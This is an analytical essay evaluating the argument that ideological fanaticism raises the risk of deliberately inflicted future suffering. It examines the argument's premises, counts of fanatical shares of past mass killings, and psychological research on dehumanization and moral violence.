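# The argument that ideological fanaticism raises the risk of deliberately created future suffering

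## The argument and its premises

Some writers on the long-term future argue that ideological fanaticism raises the risk of immense, deliberately inflicted suffering. They reason that fanatics have killed and tortured people in very large numbers before, that some believe their enemies deserve torment, and that they rarely bargain over such beliefs or give them up. With control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the argument goes, such people could inflict punishments that no past regime had the means for, and make them last indefinitely.

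David Althaus and co-authors gave the fullest statement of this view in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay published on February 12, 2026 on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites whose readers take a close interest in AI and the far future. They argue that fanaticism raises the risk of deliberate suffering, makes war more likely, and could spoil futures that would otherwise be very good. The most alarming claims depend on the risk of deliberate suffering.

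### Suffering risks and their three kinds

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has existed on Earth so far. In 2016 Althaus and Lukas Gloor wrote of "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in this field, still opens its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* with that wording. The Center thinks factory farming plausibly accounts for a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history, but it describes s-risks as catastrophes without precedent. Meat producers have killed at least 10 billion land animals every year since 1970, and by 2020 they were killing about 70 billion a year.

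Suffering on a larger scale would require many more victims. The usual assumption is that a civilization spreading through space could contain far more sentient beings than Earth does now, some of them perhaps digital minds. Philosophers dispute whether digital minds could suffer, as the Center acknowledges. If digital minds cannot suffer, the number of possible victims would be far smaller, but not zero.

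In 2018, Tobias Baumann sorted s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Deliberate suffering, which this literature usually calls "agential", is suffering that someone causes on purpose, as an aim in itself, a punishment or a threat. For example, a vengeful ruler with powerful technology might torment his opponents. Incidental suffering is a by-product of some other aim. A civilization might run enormous computations that happen to involve suffering minds, much as animals now suffer in the production of cheap meat. Natural suffering occurs without anyone causing it. Wild animals already suffer this way, and a future civilization might allow similar suffering on a much larger scale.

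The argument is about suffering that a fanatical regime wants, though such a regime could also cause suffering incidentally, for instance by exploiting digital minds for economic gain. Baumann's scheme leaves open who would want suffering. In 2020 he and Althaus pointed to malevolent individuals, meaning people with strongly elevated narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy or sadism. Althaus then added fanatics in a short note, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. A "long reflection" is a proposed period in which humanity would think carefully about its values before doing anything irreversible, and Althaus feared that it would not improve the aims of either group. Sadists may simply enjoy another's pain, while fanatics may believe that it is morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, who can include everyone outside the creed. Althaus wrote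 that he hoped to discuss fanaticism at more length, and the 2026 essay does so.

### What counts as ideological fanaticism

Althaus and his co-authors define ideological fanaticism by three traits. The first is absolute certainty about both facts and morals, which normally comes from a source the believer considers infallible, such as a scripture, party or leader. They cite Rudolf Hess's declaration that "the Führer is always right." The second is a Manichean view that divides humanity into a purely good camp and a purely evil one. The evil camp tends to grow. Stalin executed Trotskyists, who were communists themselves, and ISIS murdered Muslims it judged insufficiently pious. The third is a willingness to use any means, because law, sympathy and ordinary decency no longer restrain people who believe they are fighting a total war against evil.

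People have each of these traits to different degrees, and the most dangerous fanaticism needs a high level of all of them. One test of the definition is the "Bayesian Nazi", an imaginary man who holds Nazi beliefs but revises them in proportion to the evidence. He lacks certainty, so he is not a fanatic in the full sense. Excluding him makes more sense when the concern is harm over centuries, because evidence might one day lead him to stop. It is odd as a guide to who is dangerous now, because a man who is 95 percent sure that some people are subhuman can do to them everything that a man with no doubts can do.

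Martin Luther King Jr., the other case, strongly held views that were radical for his time, yet he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence. Strong conviction alone therefore does not make someone a fanatic. A definition that included every passionate reformer would be unfair to the argument, because it would make fanaticism look more common and more benign than the argument supposes.

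The definition is harder to apply to real populations. Althaus and his co-authors estimate that perhaps 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6 to 12 percent of humanity, could count as fanatics. They mainly use support for ideological violence as a proxy, reasoning that people who endorse such violence usually also have the certainty and the hatred. But someone who tells a pollster that violence in defense of the faith is sometimes justified may be neither certain nor hateful, and the authors grant that the total depends heavily on where one draws the line.

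They also overstate their case when they write that without Manichean hatred there is no motivation for mass harm. They attribute the deaths in King Leopold's Congo mainly to greed, so the claim holds only for harm that people want for its own sake.

Two neighboring terms need separating from this one. "Extremism" usually refers to movements at the edge of society, whereas fanatics may run the government. "Totalitarianism" refers to a political system, and it has had more attention from earlier writers on long-term political dangers. Althaus and his co-authors prefer to start from the mindset because it often comes before the system: Lenin was calling for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906, eleven years before he had a state. They add that sufficiently powerful AI might let one person or a small group do enormous harm without governing anybody. (Decision theorists use "fanaticism"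 for something else altogether, the preference for a tiny chance of an enormous good over a near-certain modest one.)

### The five premises

Set out step by step, the argument has five premises.

1. Record: fanatical movements have been a main cause of deliberate mass harm.
2. Motive: some fanatics want their enemies to suffer, greatly and for long, as an end in itself.
3. Refusal: they reject compromise and will not revise their views.
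4. Power: they may gain or keep a lasting share of power, including control of advanced AI.
5. Permanence: advanced AI would let them carry out these aims and fix them in place.

The historical record supports the other premises, but they do not strictly depend on it. Althaus and his co-authors count fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. If the number were two, fanatics with superintelligent AI might still be dangerous, but there would be less reason to expect it.

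The motive premise also needs its own evidence, because historians of atrocity mostly count deaths, and a movement that wants its enemies dead does not necessarily want them in pain. Endless punishment would even conflict with extermination, since it requires keeping the victims alive. The premise usually rests on retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself. Most people hold some version of this view, but they would punish only a fairly small number of serious offenders, for a finite time. The fear is that fanaticism removes these limits. Althaus and his co-authors looked for such attitudes directly, in a survey that asked people in six countries whether humans should create a hell if none existed.

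Fanatics' refusal to bargain or reconsider matters because it rules out the two gentlest ways to prevent the suffering. Other groups might offer fanatics something they want in return for sparing their victims, which philosophers call moral trade, but this fails if the fanatics regard any bargain as betrayal. An AI might also act on what its owners would want after learning more and thinking longer. If the owners' strongest wish is to have been right all along, the AI would still work toward their original goals.

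The power premise requires less than world domination. Althaus and his co-authors think fanatics are more likely to disappear than to win outright, but they take seriously a future in which several powers coexist and fanatics permanently hold a small part. They argue that controlling 1 percent of the reachable universe could be enough to cause astronomical suffering.

AI bears most directly on permanence. Much AI safety research aims at intent-aligned AI, which reliably tries to do what the person or group directing it wants. If Stalin were directing such an AI, its alignment would offer no protection and would make his orders easier to carry out. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly holds that alignment with human intent appears neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks. A further fear is lock-in, in which particular values or rulers become so entrenched that nothing is likely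 to displace them.

The argument requires the same people to have the motive, the power and the refusal to compromise, which makes it harder to assess than a list of premises suggests. The overall probability would be the product of the chance that fanatics hold lasting power, the chance that those fanatics want endless suffering, the chance that they also refuse every bargain and never reconsider, and so on. Surveys of the general public do not measure these conditional chances. Fanatical movements contain conformists and cynical opportunists as well as believers, according to the 2026 essay. A movement led by cynics could hold great power but have little desire for eternal punishment, while one led by its cruelest believers would be more dangerous than any survey average suggests.

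### A modest conclusion and a strong one

These premises can support two conclusions. The modest one is that fanaticism raises the risk of deliberate suffering on a vast scale. It holds if deliberate s-risks are even slightly more probable in a future where fanatics hold a lasting share of power than in an otherwise identical future where they don't. For this conclusion, each premise about the future needs only some real chance of being true.

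The strong conclusion is that fanaticism is a leading source of the worst outcomes. Evidence about fanatics alone cannot establish this, because it also depends on how much danger comes from indifferent civilizations, sadistic rulers who believe in nothing, and AI systems that escape human control. Althaus and his co-authors lean tentatively towards the strong conclusion. They write that the very worst outcomes "may" come from fanatical or malevolent people misusing obedient AI, and not from AI that has escaped human control. They also consider it plausible that deliberate s-risks make up most of the expected badness of the future. Expected badness weights each outcome's badness by its probability, so an improbable outcome can dominate the total if it is bad enough.

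One reason to think deliberate suffering could be that bad is that someone who wants pain for its own sake will look for ways to produce more of it, whereas a farm or factory causes only as much as its business happens to involve. Advanced technology would make those ways easier to find. The Center on Long-Term Risk, however, thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, and it includes agents who cause massive suffering unintentionally among the most likely foreseeable causes of s-risks.

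### Why motives would come to matter more

The strong conclusion depends on a claim by Althaus and his co-authors that technology is steadily removing harms that nobody chose. Most deaths today still come from such causes, including aging, infection, accidents and hunger, but deaths from infectious disease and starvation have fallen dramatically since 1800. Althaus and his co-authors leave natural and accidental deaths out of their historical count because these reveal little about what anyone wants. They argue that if civilization lasts long enough to reach "technological maturity", a hypothetical stage at which it has tremendous control over its surroundings, little would happen by accident. The state of the world would depend increasingly on the terminal preferences of powerful agents, meaning what they want for its own sake. Past behavior that reveals such preferences would then be the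 best guide to future harm.

The claim is partly arithmetic. Let D, I and N be the amounts of deliberate, incidental and natural suffering. The deliberate share is D/(D + I + N), which approaches one as I and N shrink towards zero, however small D may be. If the only suffering in the world were that of a single tortured prisoner, the deliberate share would be 100 percent, but that world would be far better than the present one. So the claim, if true, establishes what kind of suffering would remain but not how much. An s-risk requires D itself to grow enormously, and the case for that rests on motive, power and permanence.

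The claim is reasonable for natural suffering, provided that the people with the technology are willing to use it. It fits incidental suffering less well. Factory farming grew as technology improved, because industrial methods made meat cheap and few buyers cared enough about the animals to pay more.

A defender of the claim can answer that people who eat meat do not want animals to suffer. Nothing they want would stop them from accepting a substitute that was as good and as cheap but involved no suffering, whereas no substitute will satisfy a person who wants his enemy in pain. This difference is real, but how much it matters depends on whether the alternatives are as good and as cheap. If computations that involve suffering kept even a slight advantage, a civilization competing with rivals might go on running them for a very long time without anyone wishing harm. Althaus and his co-authors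 concede something close to this in a footnote, where they say that evolutionary, economic and other structural forces will largely shape what powerful agents come to want.

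## How far fanaticism caused past atrocities

The record premise is that fanatical movements have been a main cause of deliberate mass harm. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and his co-authors support it with a list of atrocities and their judgment of what drove each one. The list is good evidence that fanatics were involved in most of the killing, weaker evidence that their beliefs caused it, and still weaker evidence that they wanted their victims to suffer.

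### Building the count

The list covers 116 events of intentional mass killing since 1800, each with more than 100,000 deaths, and 266 million deaths in all. Atrocity tolls are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few events make up most of the total. The ten worst account for 181 million, or 68 percent.

Althaus and his co-authors judge eight of those ten to be fanatical. The eight include the regimes of Stalin and Mao, the Second World War (which they split into three entries) and the Taiping Rebellion, a nineteenth-century war in China in which followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought to rid the world of "demons". They attribute the other two, King Leopold's Congo and the First World War, mainly to greed and to competition between great powers, respectively.

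An atrocity counts as fanatical only if fanaticism was at least one of its few most important causes. They think it may have been the most important cause in only a few cases, notably the Holocaust and the Cultural Revolution. Eight out of ten therefore measures how often fanaticism contributed heavily, not how many people would have lived without it.

A closer breakdown covers only the events with more than 500,000 deaths, which account for 253 million of the 266 million. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million of these deaths (69 percent) and clearly non-fanatical actors for 40 million (16 percent), which leaves about 39 million that fit neither label. Totalitarian regimes killed 153 million people (60 percent), other authoritarian regimes 76 million (30 percent) and democracies less than 3 percent. The two groupings overlap heavily, since regimes that were both fanatical and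 totalitarian killed 138 million people. We therefore cannot tell from the totals alone whether the beliefs or the political system mattered more.

All of these numbers are rough. In *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022), Jonathan Leader Maynard gives a range of 80 million to 200 million civilians killed in organized campaigns since 1900. The ten worst atrocities also provide fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence, because three were part of the same war, and Stalin and Mao shared much of their doctrine.

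### Other ways of counting

Merging the three entries for the Second World War would leave eight atrocities, six of them fanatical. Two other events would then enter the top ten, and the fanatical total would be between six and eight, depending on which events they were. Adjusting for world population would also change the list. The Napoleonic Wars killed about 6 million people when the world had only about a billion, and Althaus and his co-authors expect that the adjustment would move these wars into the top ten and reduce the fanatical entries to seven.

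The share of deaths is a better measure than the score because regrouping the war does not change the number of dead. The authors consider the Second World War, Mao's China, Stalin's USSR and the Taiping Rebellion unambiguously fanatical, and they call the more than 100 million people killed in these four events a clear majority. But 100 million is 55 percent of the deaths in the ten worst atrocities and only 38 percent of the 266 million deaths in the whole period. To reach a majority for the whole period, the four events would need higher death tolls, or deaths from other fanatical events would have to be added.

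The choice of which famines to include makes more difference. The authors left out the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, reasoning that colonial rule and free-market doctrine worsened natural droughts but nobody set out to starve the population. They also left out some 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward, which they attribute to delusional theories about farming. They included the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because the evidence suggests that Stalin made it worse on purpose. They apply this requirement of intent less strictly to the nineteenth century, where records are poor. For example, they count all the deaths in the Taiping Rebellion, though they estimate that only about half came from direct violence.

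Althaus says that including famines would make little difference, because fanatical zeal clearly drove the Great Leap Forward. That may be so, but the Great Leap Forward would then be an example of fanatics causing harm incidentally, which is not evidence of a wish to hurt anyone.

The choice of 1800 as a starting point also matters because it leaves out large earlier atrocities. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, mostly before then. Luke Muehlhauser converted death tolls compiled by Matthew White into shares of world population. By his figures, the Mongol conquests under Genghis Khan killed 37.5 million people, or 9.5 percent of humanity, compared with 2.9 percent for the Second World War.

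The table below applies these changes to the 253 million deaths in the larger events. It uses 20 million deaths for the Taiping Rebellion, 30 million for the Indian famines, and 30 million for the two slave trades together. It classes the slave trades and the Mongol conquests as non-fanatical.

| Change to the count | Total deaths | Fanatical share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 253 million | 69% |
| Taiping toll halved | 243 million | 67% |
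| Famines added, Great Leap Forward as fanatical | 313 million | 65% |
| Famines added, Great Leap Forward as non-fanatical | 313 million | 56% |
| Slave trades and Mongol conquests added | 320.5 million | 54% |
| All additions, Great Leap Forward as fanatical | 380.5 million | 54% |
| All additions, Great Leap Forward as non-fanatical | 380.5 million | 46% |

The fanatical share falls below half only in the last row. These tests are harsh because they add large non-fanatical events from before 1800 but leave out the religious wars and persecutions of the same centuries. The finding that the fanatical share is above half is fairly secure for the period since 1800, but much less so for history as a whole.

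It is also harder to say what counts as fanatical in earlier periods. J.M. Berger, in *The Long History of Violent Extremism*, points out that the ideological justifications that survive from the ancient world are often incomplete. Althaus and his co-authors observe that Genghis Khan may have come to believe that heaven had given him a right to rule the world, but a critic answers that his empire tolerated many religions. Althaus and his co-authors also suggest that ancient rulers in general were dogmatic, tribal and violent enough to count as fanatics. If nearly everyone in power was a fanatic, though, fanaticism cannot explain why only some of them committed atrocities.

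The count measures how many atrocities involved fanatics, but a forecast depends on how likely fanatics are to commit atrocities. If f is the average share of humanity living under fanatical power since 1800, and the unclear deaths are treated as non-fanatical, then fanatical powers killed (0.69/f) ÷ (0.31/(1 − f)) times as many people per person ruled as other powers did. If f was 20 percent, they were about nine times as deadly. If it was 50 percent, they were a little over twice as deadly, and at 69 percent there would be no difference. The authors estimate that regimes that are clearly fanatical now govern about 2 percent of the world's people. The share was far higher in the 1940s, but an average above half since 1800 seems unlikely, so the association is probably real and fairly strong.

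### Whether the result is circular

Some critics suspect that counting only intentional deaths guarantees a link to fanaticism. Althaus replies that people also kill intentionally for strategic advantage, for resources or out of personal megalomania, and that two of the ten worst atrocities were not fanatical. He is right that the result could have been different.

However, the list excludes most famines, and with them much of the harm that governments have done through indifference, so it can show who kills the most people on purpose but not who causes the most deaths. That is enough to support the modest conclusion that fanaticism raises the risk of deliberate suffering, but it cannot help establish the strong conclusion, which compares deliberate harm with other kinds.

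The definition of fanaticism creates a more serious difficulty. One of its three traits is willingness to use any means, and the plainest sign of that trait is mass killing. Anyone who infers the trait from the killing is bound to find that fanatics did most of the killing. Identifying fanatics from evidence that predates the killing would avoid this problem, and Althaus and his co-authors can do so for some leaders. Hitler, for example, set out his racial certainties and his case for violence in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he took power. Finding such evidence for 116 events would be much harder. Althaus and his co-authors, who stress that they are not historians, made the judgments themselves. Using historians who did not know the hypothesis would provide a better test.

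### Power and war as rival explanations

Perhaps atrocities happen mainly because one side is too strong for its victims to resist. The Mongols fought in a way their neighbors could not match, and European colonizers had far better weapons than the peoples they conquered. On this view, the conquerors' beliefs made little difference.

The authors reply that a large imbalance can even reduce violence, because the weaker side gives in. They point to the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was dominant and wars between states were unusually rare. They argue that the stronger side's aims matter most. One 25-year period is weak evidence that imbalance reduces violence, and it included the Rwandan genocide of 1994 and the killing of 300,000 people in Darfur.

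A better reply is that imbalance of power is too common to explain much by itself. Almost every government could kill large numbers of its own unarmed citizens, and most do not. Power and belief can also work together. In PBS's *Worse Than War*, Daniel Goldhagen notes that Europeans regularly used murderous methods against non-European peoples that they did not use against their European enemies. He attributes the difference to racism, which is a belief, and impunity, which comes from power.

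A different objection is that the killers often held fanatical beliefs but the wars would have happened anyway. Germans resented their country's treatment after the First World War, and Chinese rebels had real grievances against their rulers. Althaus and his co-authors accept much of this. They list political and economic instability, competition for power, exploitation, historical grievances and leaders' personalities among the causes. They also think these causes reinforce one another, since instability makes fanatical ideas more appealing and fanatics then create more instability. But they claim that some atrocities, such as the Holocaust and Stalin's Great Purge, would probably not have happened without the ideology.

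This claim has good support for the killing of civilians. Leader Maynard discusses the Ottoman Empire, which destroyed much of its Armenian population in 1915–17, partly because its leaders feared that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia. Most Armenians did not, less extreme precautions were available, and other European empires with similar worries about minorities did not try to annihilate them. Some mass killings also hurt the killers. Stalin's purge of the Red Army left it very weak when Germany invaded four years later. In Guatemala, the army's massacres of Maya communities drove many Maya to join the guerrillas. Circumstances alone do not explain such choices, because other leaders in similar circumstances chose differently.

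The claim is weaker for deaths in battle, which are in the count because it includes whole wars. Without Nazism, Germany might still have fought a war to reverse its losses, though presumably not one that included the Holocaust. Nobody can know how many of the 174 million deaths fanaticism caused, because that depends on which wars less fanatical governments would have fought.

### What scholars of mass killing dispute

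Scholars have argued for decades over how far belief caused past atrocities. Goldhagen takes the most extreme position, holding that "eliminationist anti-Semitism" among ordinary Germans was both necessary and sufficient to motivate the Holocaust. Sceptics think ideology mostly provides excuses. Some explain mass killing as a useful way for leaders to hold power or win wars. Others stress orders, peer pressure and bureaucratic routine, which can make people kill regardless of what they believe.

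In *Final Solutions*, the political scientist Benjamin Valentino emphasizes strategy in explaining mass killing, which he defines as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. He studies communist regimes, ethnic genocides and campaigns against guerrillas. According to Gregory Stanton's review of the book, Valentino regards mass killing as a rational choice by elites who perceive threats and want to gain or keep power.

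This is less damaging to the record premise than it sounds, because a leader can choose his methods coldly while pursuing a fanatical goal. Valentino himself observes that few scholars have overlooked the central role of ideology in some of the century's bloodiest killings (quoted in Leader Maynard, *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, 2014). Campaigns against guerrillas are a bigger problem for the premise, because a government may kill villagers only to deprive rebels of food and shelter, without believing that the villagers are evil.

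Scott Straus, another political scientist, argues that leaders are more likely to see a group as a danger in a crisis if their political community's founding story excludes that group. He also points out that most wars and upheavals pass without mass killing, so a crisis alone doesn't explain why it happens.

Leader Maynard argues that ideology is essential to every mass killing, but that utopian dreams and extraordinary hatreds do not matter most. In his account, hardliners take ordinary ideas about security and push them to extremes. They present civilians as threats, criminals and outsiders, praise violence against them as a duty, promise great benefits from it, and insist that there is no alternative. Few of those who carry out the killing are true believers. Many half-believe, go along with others or want promotion, and an ideology embedded in institutions can direct even those who privately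 reject it.

Leader Maynard's conclusion that ideology always matters only partly supports Althaus and his co-authors. By "ideology" he means any distinctive political worldview, so his conclusion does not imply that fanaticism always matters. A hardliner can see a minority as a mortal danger without being certain about everything or dividing all of humanity into good and evil. If such hardliners did much of the killing, past atrocities are a poorer guide to the future that Althaus and his co-authors fear, because people who kill for security have little reason to keep tormenting a defeated enemy. However, they may never feel secure if the threat is imaginary. For example, no military victory could have disproved the Nazi belief in a Jewish world conspiracy.

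### Killing by liberal states

One of Leader Maynard's four main cases is the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War, in which democracies deliberately attacked civilians on an enormous scale. Critics of the 2026 essay point to Indonesia in 1965–66, where the army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in a purge of communists, while Western governments encouraged them and supplied intelligence. Leader Maynard agrees that the United States heavily facilitated the killing there and in Guatemala, and that ideology was part of the reason.

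Althaus accepts that the United States bears substantial responsibility for these atrocities, but argues that fanatical anti-communism largely drove them, since it divided the world into good and evil and justified any means of defeating the enemy. He sees them as failures of liberal democracies to live up to their principles. He responds to the objection that communists make the same excuse for Stalin by arguing that American officials had to hide their operations from Congress and the public, and that the government eventually declassified the documents, whereas a communist party that holds all power and suppresses its class enemies is carrying out its doctrine.

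The difference in institutions is real, but if officials of a liberal democracy could act as fanatics under the pressure of the Cold War, fanaticism is not confined to a few recognizable regimes and movements. The reply also risks applying the label after the fact to anyone who backed a massacre. *Mein Kampf* provides independent evidence of Hitler's fanaticism. A similar case against American policymakers would need evidence of certainty and hatred from before 1965, apart from the killing itself.

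A million deaths in Indonesia would make little difference to the overall count, at 0.4 percent of the 253 million. The Indian famines count more heavily against liberal government. Attributing those deaths to a parliamentary state, though one in which the victims had no vote, would raise the democratic share from less than 3 percent to roughly a tenth. Totalitarian regimes would still be responsible for more than half of the total.

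### Deaths and suffering

Althaus and his co-authors counted deaths because they are easier to measure than misery, and they acknowledge that torture is probably the form of harm most relevant to s-risks. A death toll can be a poor measure of misery. North Korea's government has caused a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, too few to be included in the breakdown of larger events. Yet most of its 26 million people are extremely poor, and nearly half are malnourished. Political prisoners face forced labor, torture and summary execution. South Koreans, who lived under the same government as North Koreans until the middle of the twentieth century, are now more than 20 times as wealthy and much freer.

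The paper presents this contrast as almost a natural experiment in the harm that fanaticism can do. A common response is that the contrast shows the importance of institutions, but the paper argues that Kim Il Sung and his ideology created North Korea's institutions. Even if that is right, North Korea is doubtful evidence for the motive premise, because a government can cause suffering on this scale without valuing it for its own sake. Its camps serve to crush dissent and frighten everyone else, and its poverty is largely a by-product of how the country is run.

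Much of the torture in the historical record was a means to another end. Stalin's police deliberately inflicted extreme pain on hundreds of thousands of people, but they did it to extract confessions to imaginary treason, and they ended it by shooting the victims. The Nazis' industrial system of extermination also caused terrible suffering, but its purpose was to get rid of the victims.

A ranking by years of suffering might differ considerably from a ranking by deaths. The slave trades would probably rise, since slaveholders kept millions of people in misery for as long as they could work, mainly for profit. People who wanted labor, and who might have accepted a cheaper substitute, therefore imposed some of the longest deliberate captivity in history. Factory farming, which the authors also left out, would raise the same question about animals.

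People convinced of their own righteousness have repeatedly overcome ordinary sympathy and killed on a vast scale. This removes one reason to doubt that such people could want endless punishment. More direct evidence would be cases in which fanatics kept their enemies alive to prolong their pain, even though doing so gained them no labor, information or obedience.

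## Why ideological violence turns cruel

People who torture an enemy may have stopped seeing him as human, or they may see him as a human being who deserves it. Psychologists have a theory for each possibility, and which one is right matters a lot for the motive premise, the claim that some fanatics want their enemies to suffer as an end in itself.

Most people find it hard to hurt others because they feel sympathy and obligation towards fellow human beings. According to the older theory, dehumanization removes these feelings, so little restrains perpetrators who have come to see their victims as less than human.

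The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai proposed a rival theory in their book *Virtuous Violence* (2014). They argue that people often hurt others because they think it is right. A man who kills his sister to cleanse the family's honor is acting on his moral sense rather than suppressing it.

Someone who merely fails to see his victims as human has no particular reason to make them suffer. He might work them to death if they were useful, or kill them quickly if they were in the way. *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) points out that such a person would have no need to humiliate his victims, put them through show trials or force them to watch one another suffer. Someone who wants to punish, by contrast, needs a victim who can feel pain and understand the reason for it, and the victim's pain can be the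 whole purpose of this moral violence.

### Harm for money and harm as punishment

Rai and colleagues ran five experiments with Americans recruited online and paid 25 cents each. They defined dehumanization narrowly, as failing to see someone as having a mind, meaning the ability to plan, feel pain, love or hate.

The first two experiments were surveys. In the first, of 187 people, those who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of sweatshops and animal experiments (a correlation of −0.39, where 0 would mean no relationship). Views about the minds of murderers and enemy soldiers were unrelated to approval of killing them (−0.01). In the second, 101 people were asked only about drone strikes. Those who saw less of a mind in Iraqi civilians approved more of strikes that killed civilians as a side effect (−0.34), but those who saw less of a mind in ISIS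 terrorists did not approve more of strikes that killed terrorists.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers asked 363 people to imagine that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some would get $2 million for it, while others learned that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. Half read that he was a 29-year-old called John who was "ambitious and imaginative, but also high-strung and insecure". The other half read only that he was a man. The bare description raised willingness to hurt him for money from 3.90 to 4.64 on a seven-point scale. It made almost no difference to willingness to hurt him as punishment (4.04, compared with 4.13 for John).

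The remaining experiments tested the reverse effect, whether imagining harm changes how people see the victim. Participants who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for $10 rated him as having less of a mind than participants who imagined no harm (3.91 against 4.46 out of 5). Imagining the same act as punishment for an evil man did not lower his rating. When the evil man was asleep, and so seemed to have less of a mind already, imagining his punishment raised the rating from 2.98 to 3.60. Participants who imagined punishing him seemed to want him to have a mind that could experience the punishment.

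Only the thumb experiment tests whether dehumanization makes people more willing to do harm, and its result is weaker than it looks. The description had a statistically significant effect on harm for money but not on punishment, and the difference between the two effects was not significant (p = 0.086). With about 90 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a half-point effect on punishment. Pinpricks and broken thumbs are also brief, hypothetical penalties. The experiments give some support to the idea that punishers want a victim with a mind, but no reason to think that they want the pain to last.

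Some punishers may want the punishment to end. Rai and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Friederike Funk and others, which found that punishment satisfies people when the wrongdoer responds to its message. If that is typical, much moral violence would naturally stop once the victim showed remorse or submitted. Endless punishment would require punishers who reject their victims' remorse or think them incapable of it.

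### Nazi propaganda before and during the Holocaust

In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) looked for similar attitudes in Nazi propaganda. They took 140 speeches, articles, posters and other pieces from an archive of English translations and extracted about 57,000 words of text referring to Jews. They then counted words for two kinds of mental capacity, "experience" (feelings and sensations) and "agency" (thinking and acting on purpose). They dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces began indiscriminately murdering Jewish civilians in Belarus and Lithuania.

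From 1927 until July 1941, experience words became steadily rarer in passages about Jews, although they became more common in other passages from the same pieces. Agency words showed no clear trend over that period but jumped afterward, as propagandists wrote more about Jews' plans and goals and more often used words such as "evil" and "infernal".

Each theory fits part of this pattern. We would expect the decline before 1941 if propagandists were wearing down their readers' sympathy, while the later language reads more like an accusation. Landry and colleagues call the later change demonization and speculate that it gave an excuse to the many executioners who felt revulsion after shooting civilians, or that it arose because Jews seemed more threatening once the invasion of the Soviet Union began to fail.

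The evidence is thin, though. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyze, and the gaps were worst before July 1941. One person selected all the passages, and many of the effects were small. Word counts also don't show how a word is used. "Sadistic" and "hatred" count as experience words, and both became more common during the Holocaust, but a propagandist who calls Jews sadistic is accusing them of cruelty, not acknowledging that they can suffer.

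Dehumanizing language also does not show what the killers believed. Rai and colleagues suggest that comparing Jews to rats reduced the German public's sympathy more than it fueled Nazi officials' hatred. A regime might well benefit from having both a committed core that wants to punish and a population that does not care enough to object. Dehumanization could also be part of the creed itself. Steizinger, in *The Significance of Dehumanization*, traces it to the racial doctrine of the Nazi ideologist Alfred Rosenberg, who gave Germans a theory of human nature that justified their privilege.

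### Vermin, criminals and monsters

The psychologist Harriet Over, in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, doubts that perpetrators commonly see their victims as less than human. People use animal comparisons for their own side too. Rwandan propagandists called Tutsis snakes, but American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their flag to represent themselves. Propagandists also mix animal insults with words that make sense only for people. In a 1939 work, the Nazi writer Hermann Esser called Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but also swindlers, thieves and deceivers. Being less than human also does not by itself put a creature in danger, since people cherish their pets.

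Over also objects to how psychologists measure dehumanization. Many ask whether people think a group has qualities such as warmth, civility and rationality. But spite and disloyalty are also distinctively human, and people readily attribute them to their enemies. A low score on the positive qualities may therefore show only that people dislike the group.

Over's most relevant challenge concerns humiliation. People don't force rats to watch other rats die, or shame a rat in public as a warning to the rest. She follows the philosopher Kate Manne in arguing that people who do such things to human beings recognize, at least implicitly, that their victims are human. Over thinks propagandists call people lice because the insult conveys that the group is dirty, lowly, threatening and all alike.

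Researchers in the field were not persuaded by Over's critique of the dehumanization hypothesis. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, called the view she criticized an unrecognizable straw man. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, thought her challenges exaggerated but welcomed the questions she raised. Many psychologists treat dehumanization as a matter of degree, so the fact that the Nazis credited Jews with cunning does not refute them. Over, in *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, answered that her critics should specify what evidence would prove them wrong. By the critics' own account, people sometimes dehumanize friends and even themselves, which makes it unclear why dehumanization should lead to harm.

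The philosopher David Livingstone Smith now argues instead that perpetrators see their victims as human and subhuman at the same time, and that this contradiction makes the victims seem monstrous. In Cardiff University's *How Dehumanization Works*, he gives the example of American newspapers that called a Black man an "incarnate monster" and "the most inhuman monster known in current history". Over's objection is that cartoon animals are also part human and do not horrify anyone. This is weak, because nobody believes that cartoon animals are real, let alone dangerous. Her demand for a test is harder to answer, since Smith's theory fits propaganda whether it calls people vermin, criminals or both.

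If Smith is right, a supposed monster is in a worse position than an animal or a criminal. People do not blame a rat for its character, and they usually allow a criminal some rights, but they can hold a monster fully responsible and still deny it any claim to mercy. *Normative dehumanization and the ordinary concept of a true human* describes a milder version, in which people accept that someone is biologically human but think he lacks any deep commitment to good values. Its four studies provide evidence that this attitude differs from mere dislike.

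### Newer tests

The largest recent test supports dehumanization researchers' claim that dehumanization is more than dislike. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) combined studies with 128,022 participants. Dehumanization had a correlation of 0.35 with support for violence, compared with 0.16 for dislike, and dislike added almost nothing once the researchers accounted for dehumanization. The comparison was somewhat unfair because most of the studies measured dislike only as cold feelings. Intense emotions such as anger had a correlation of 0.25 with support for violence, and prejudice had a correlation of 0.33.

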